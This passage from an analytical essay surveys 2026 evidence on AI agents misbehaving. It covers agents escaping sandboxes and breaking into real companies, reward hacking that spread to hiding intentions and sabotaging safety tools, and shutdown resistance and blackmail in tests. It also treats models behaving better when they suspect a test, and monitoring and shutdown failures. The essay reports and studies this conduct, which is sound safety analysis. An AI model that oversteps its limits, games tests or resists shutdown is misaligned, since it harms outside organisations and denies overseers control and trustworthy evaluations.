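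The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be chance. It also doesn't follow ability, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models in the world and cheated least. Two companies improved a great deal between versions. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, and Claude Opus 5 had scored 14.1% before Opus 5.5 brought the figure down. These results count against the view that misbehaviour rises automatically with intelligence, but the pessimists of the early debate mostly didn't claim that. They expected a capable system to behave well in tests whenever that served its goals.

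### Real websites and real companies

In 2026, agents overstepped their limits on systems whose owners had not agreed to take part in a test. The OpenAI agents that escaped a sandbox in July then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and were looking for ways to fool a benchmark's automatic scorer. Their pursuit of a better score fits the pessimists' point that a trivial goal can lead to serious misconduct.

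Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases with a different cause, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* concludes that no model had decided to break out, because the models believed what they were told. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same company's website in four runs.

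That is a fair reading, but a mistaken belief is a poor excuse if the evidence against it keeps mounting. A locksmith who has been told that a house is a film set should stop after finding a family asleep upstairs. Better goals might not have prevented the harm either, since a well-meaning agent can still do damage if it misunderstands its situation.

AISI deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5, as was then its practice. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

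By contrast, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found only the four incidents. That rate is a poor measure of the risk, because most of those agents presumably had no route to an outside system and no reason to look for one. The relevant rate for control is how often an agent oversteps when it has both a route and a reason, and Mythos 5 did so in about one run in five in that test.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added a group of milder cases from tests and everyday work. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access check, and got round limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers the behaviour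 much less severe than the break-ins. The cases are still instructive because Claude was doing ordinary jobs, not a hacking exercise, and went round ordinary obstacles when it should have stopped to ask.

Newer models do better on tests of this kind. Anthropic put several of them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this happened in 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. At Mythos 5.2's rate, an agent that does a thousand such jobs a day would still use outside files or credentials in about 31 of them.

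### Noticing and stopping

On 20 September 2026, an internal OpenAI research model working on a research question reached an outside service from a training environment that was supposed to keep it offline. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

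Nothing suggests that the model interfered with the shutdown. People had detected the problem and had the authority and the means to end it, but one step in the process failed. A hostile system could have used those two and a half hours. The early debate concentrated on machines that would resist being switched off and paid less attention to the possibility that the off switch wouldn't work.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and decided to retrain the model involved from the start. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

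The 35 seconds cover only the last step of the response. If the alert and the acknowledgement took as long as they did in September, the whole response would take over 18 minutes, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem. The pause is still good evidence against one of the pessimists' gloomy views, since a company in a fierce race did stop, at least for eleven days. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

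A company can take far longer than 15 minutes to notice a break-in. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it because the transcripts of the break-in weren't among those Anthropic believed could involve internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay only for attempts that the check recognises.

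In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that the newest models are harder to oversee than earlier ones, and that no other method can yet fully replace reading their visible reasoning.

### Training for good motives

People would have less bad behavior to catch if models had better motives. The internal constraints discussed in the early debate were meant to provide those motives. Companies try to instill them through training, and the main uncertainty is how far the results carry over to situations the training didn't cover.

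Learning to cheat on coding tasks seems to have changed how one experimental model behaved in general. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper of November 2025 about the model, which was trained on real coding tasks. After it learned to cheat on them, it began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do any of this.

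Good behaviour learned in one setting sometimes carries over to others too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Giving advice is quite different from acting well under pressure, so the model had done more than memorise answers. Training models on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training them on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why.

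When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases that resembled the test, its test score improved but its results on separate audits did not. This is a reason to be cautious about any falling misbehaviour rate, because a company whose model fails a well-known test has an incentive to train it on similar cases.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that some training generalises well on the tests they used, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Neither account comes close to meeting Yudkowsky's earlier demand for values that provably survive every change.

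### Goals, habits or misunderstandings

Three explanations have come up repeatedly for why an agent oversteps a limit. It may do so because that helps with its goal, because training left it with a habit, or because it misunderstood what people wanted. Clearer instructions fix a misunderstanding and better training can fix a habit, but a system that has worked out that overstepping helps will look for other ways when people block one.

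Researchers could separate the three by varying the conditions of a single task. For example, an agent with 100 files to process could receive a stop order after the tenth file in some runs and after the ninetieth in others.

An agent that resists in order to get the job done should resist more at file ten, when it has more to lose, and should stop if it learns that another agent will finish the work. It should also resist more when it is likely to succeed, as Omohundro's robot would. Resistance from habit should depend much less on these factors and much more on what the model did in training, and it might appear even when the job is complete. Resistance from a misunderstanding should stop once the order is clear, whichever file the agent has reached.

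By these standards, the models in the shutdown tests seem to have been pursuing their assigned task under unclear instructions. When models protected other models, or blackmailed someone without having a stated goal, it looks more like a copied habit. When models cheat despite being explicitly told not to, the cause can't be mainly a misunderstanding, but the existing tests don't show whether it is calculation or habit, and training that rewards success could produce either.

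The explanations are also hard to separate. A model that has often earned rewards by getting past obstacles may acquire a general habit of doing so, which from the outside would look much like the reasoning Omohundro described. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that training models on hard challenges trains them "to be relentless". For someone who has to stop such a system, it may hardly matter whether it persists out of habit or because it calculates that persisting serves its goals. The difference shows up in new situations, where a system that calculates will find responses that nobody trained into it.

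### When a model suspects a test

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and models increasingly recognise them. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested, but behaviour in these tests may no longer show how the model acts when it thinks the consequences are real.

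To see how misleading this could be, suppose a model recognises 92% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but oversteps in 39% of the rest. The testers would measure a rate of 0.08 × 39%, or about 3.1%. That happens to be Mythos 5.2's score in the weakened sandbox, but this imaginary model would overstep in real work as often as one that scored 39%.

There is no evidence that Anthropic's improvement came about this way, and one comparison counts against it. Opus 5.5 scored almost the same as Mythos 5.2 but voiced suspicion less often. Still, Anthropic says Mythos 5.2's suspicions make its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

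Suspicion of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the DeepMind team's runs, Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle and that getting past it was the real task. People in an escape room force locks they would leave alone in someone's house. The Claude models that broke into real companies had been told they were in a simulation, and believing this made their conduct more excusable but also more dangerous.

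A test score can be too high or too low, and repeating the same test won't correct it. Comparing runs in which a model says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't would help more, as would building tests from real work so that they contain fewer signs of being tests. Records of ordinary use are better still, but they include only the misconduct that somebody detected.

### From these systems to a superintelligence

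Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. He argues that this is little evidence that a system would resist when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which nothing harmful happened. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals, and an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. A model that ignores a shutdown notice to finish its maths may behave differently if finishing would kill someone.

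His caution also applies to reassuring results. A current model that obeys a clear order to shut down has little chance of defying its developers for long, so the tests can't distinguish an agent that accepts correction from one that would resist if it expected to win. Omohundro's robot and the robot in the off-switch game both illustrate why good behaviour at one level of ability is weak evidence about behaviour at the next. The first would leave its plug alone only until it became skilful enough to resist, and the second would defer only while it thought people knew better.

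Today's agents also work on tasks that end, and most have nothing to gain from staying switched on afterward. This removes much of the motive to resist shutdown that worried Omohundro and Bostrom. Companies are now building agents that work for longer, with more memory and wider responsibilities, and those agents will have more to lose from an interruption.

More capable models may avoid some of today's failures. A more capable Claude might have realised that the companies it was attacking were real, and a more capable Gemini might have understood at once which order came first. Whether either model then did what people wanted would depend on its motives, and a failure could no longer be blamed partly on misunderstanding.
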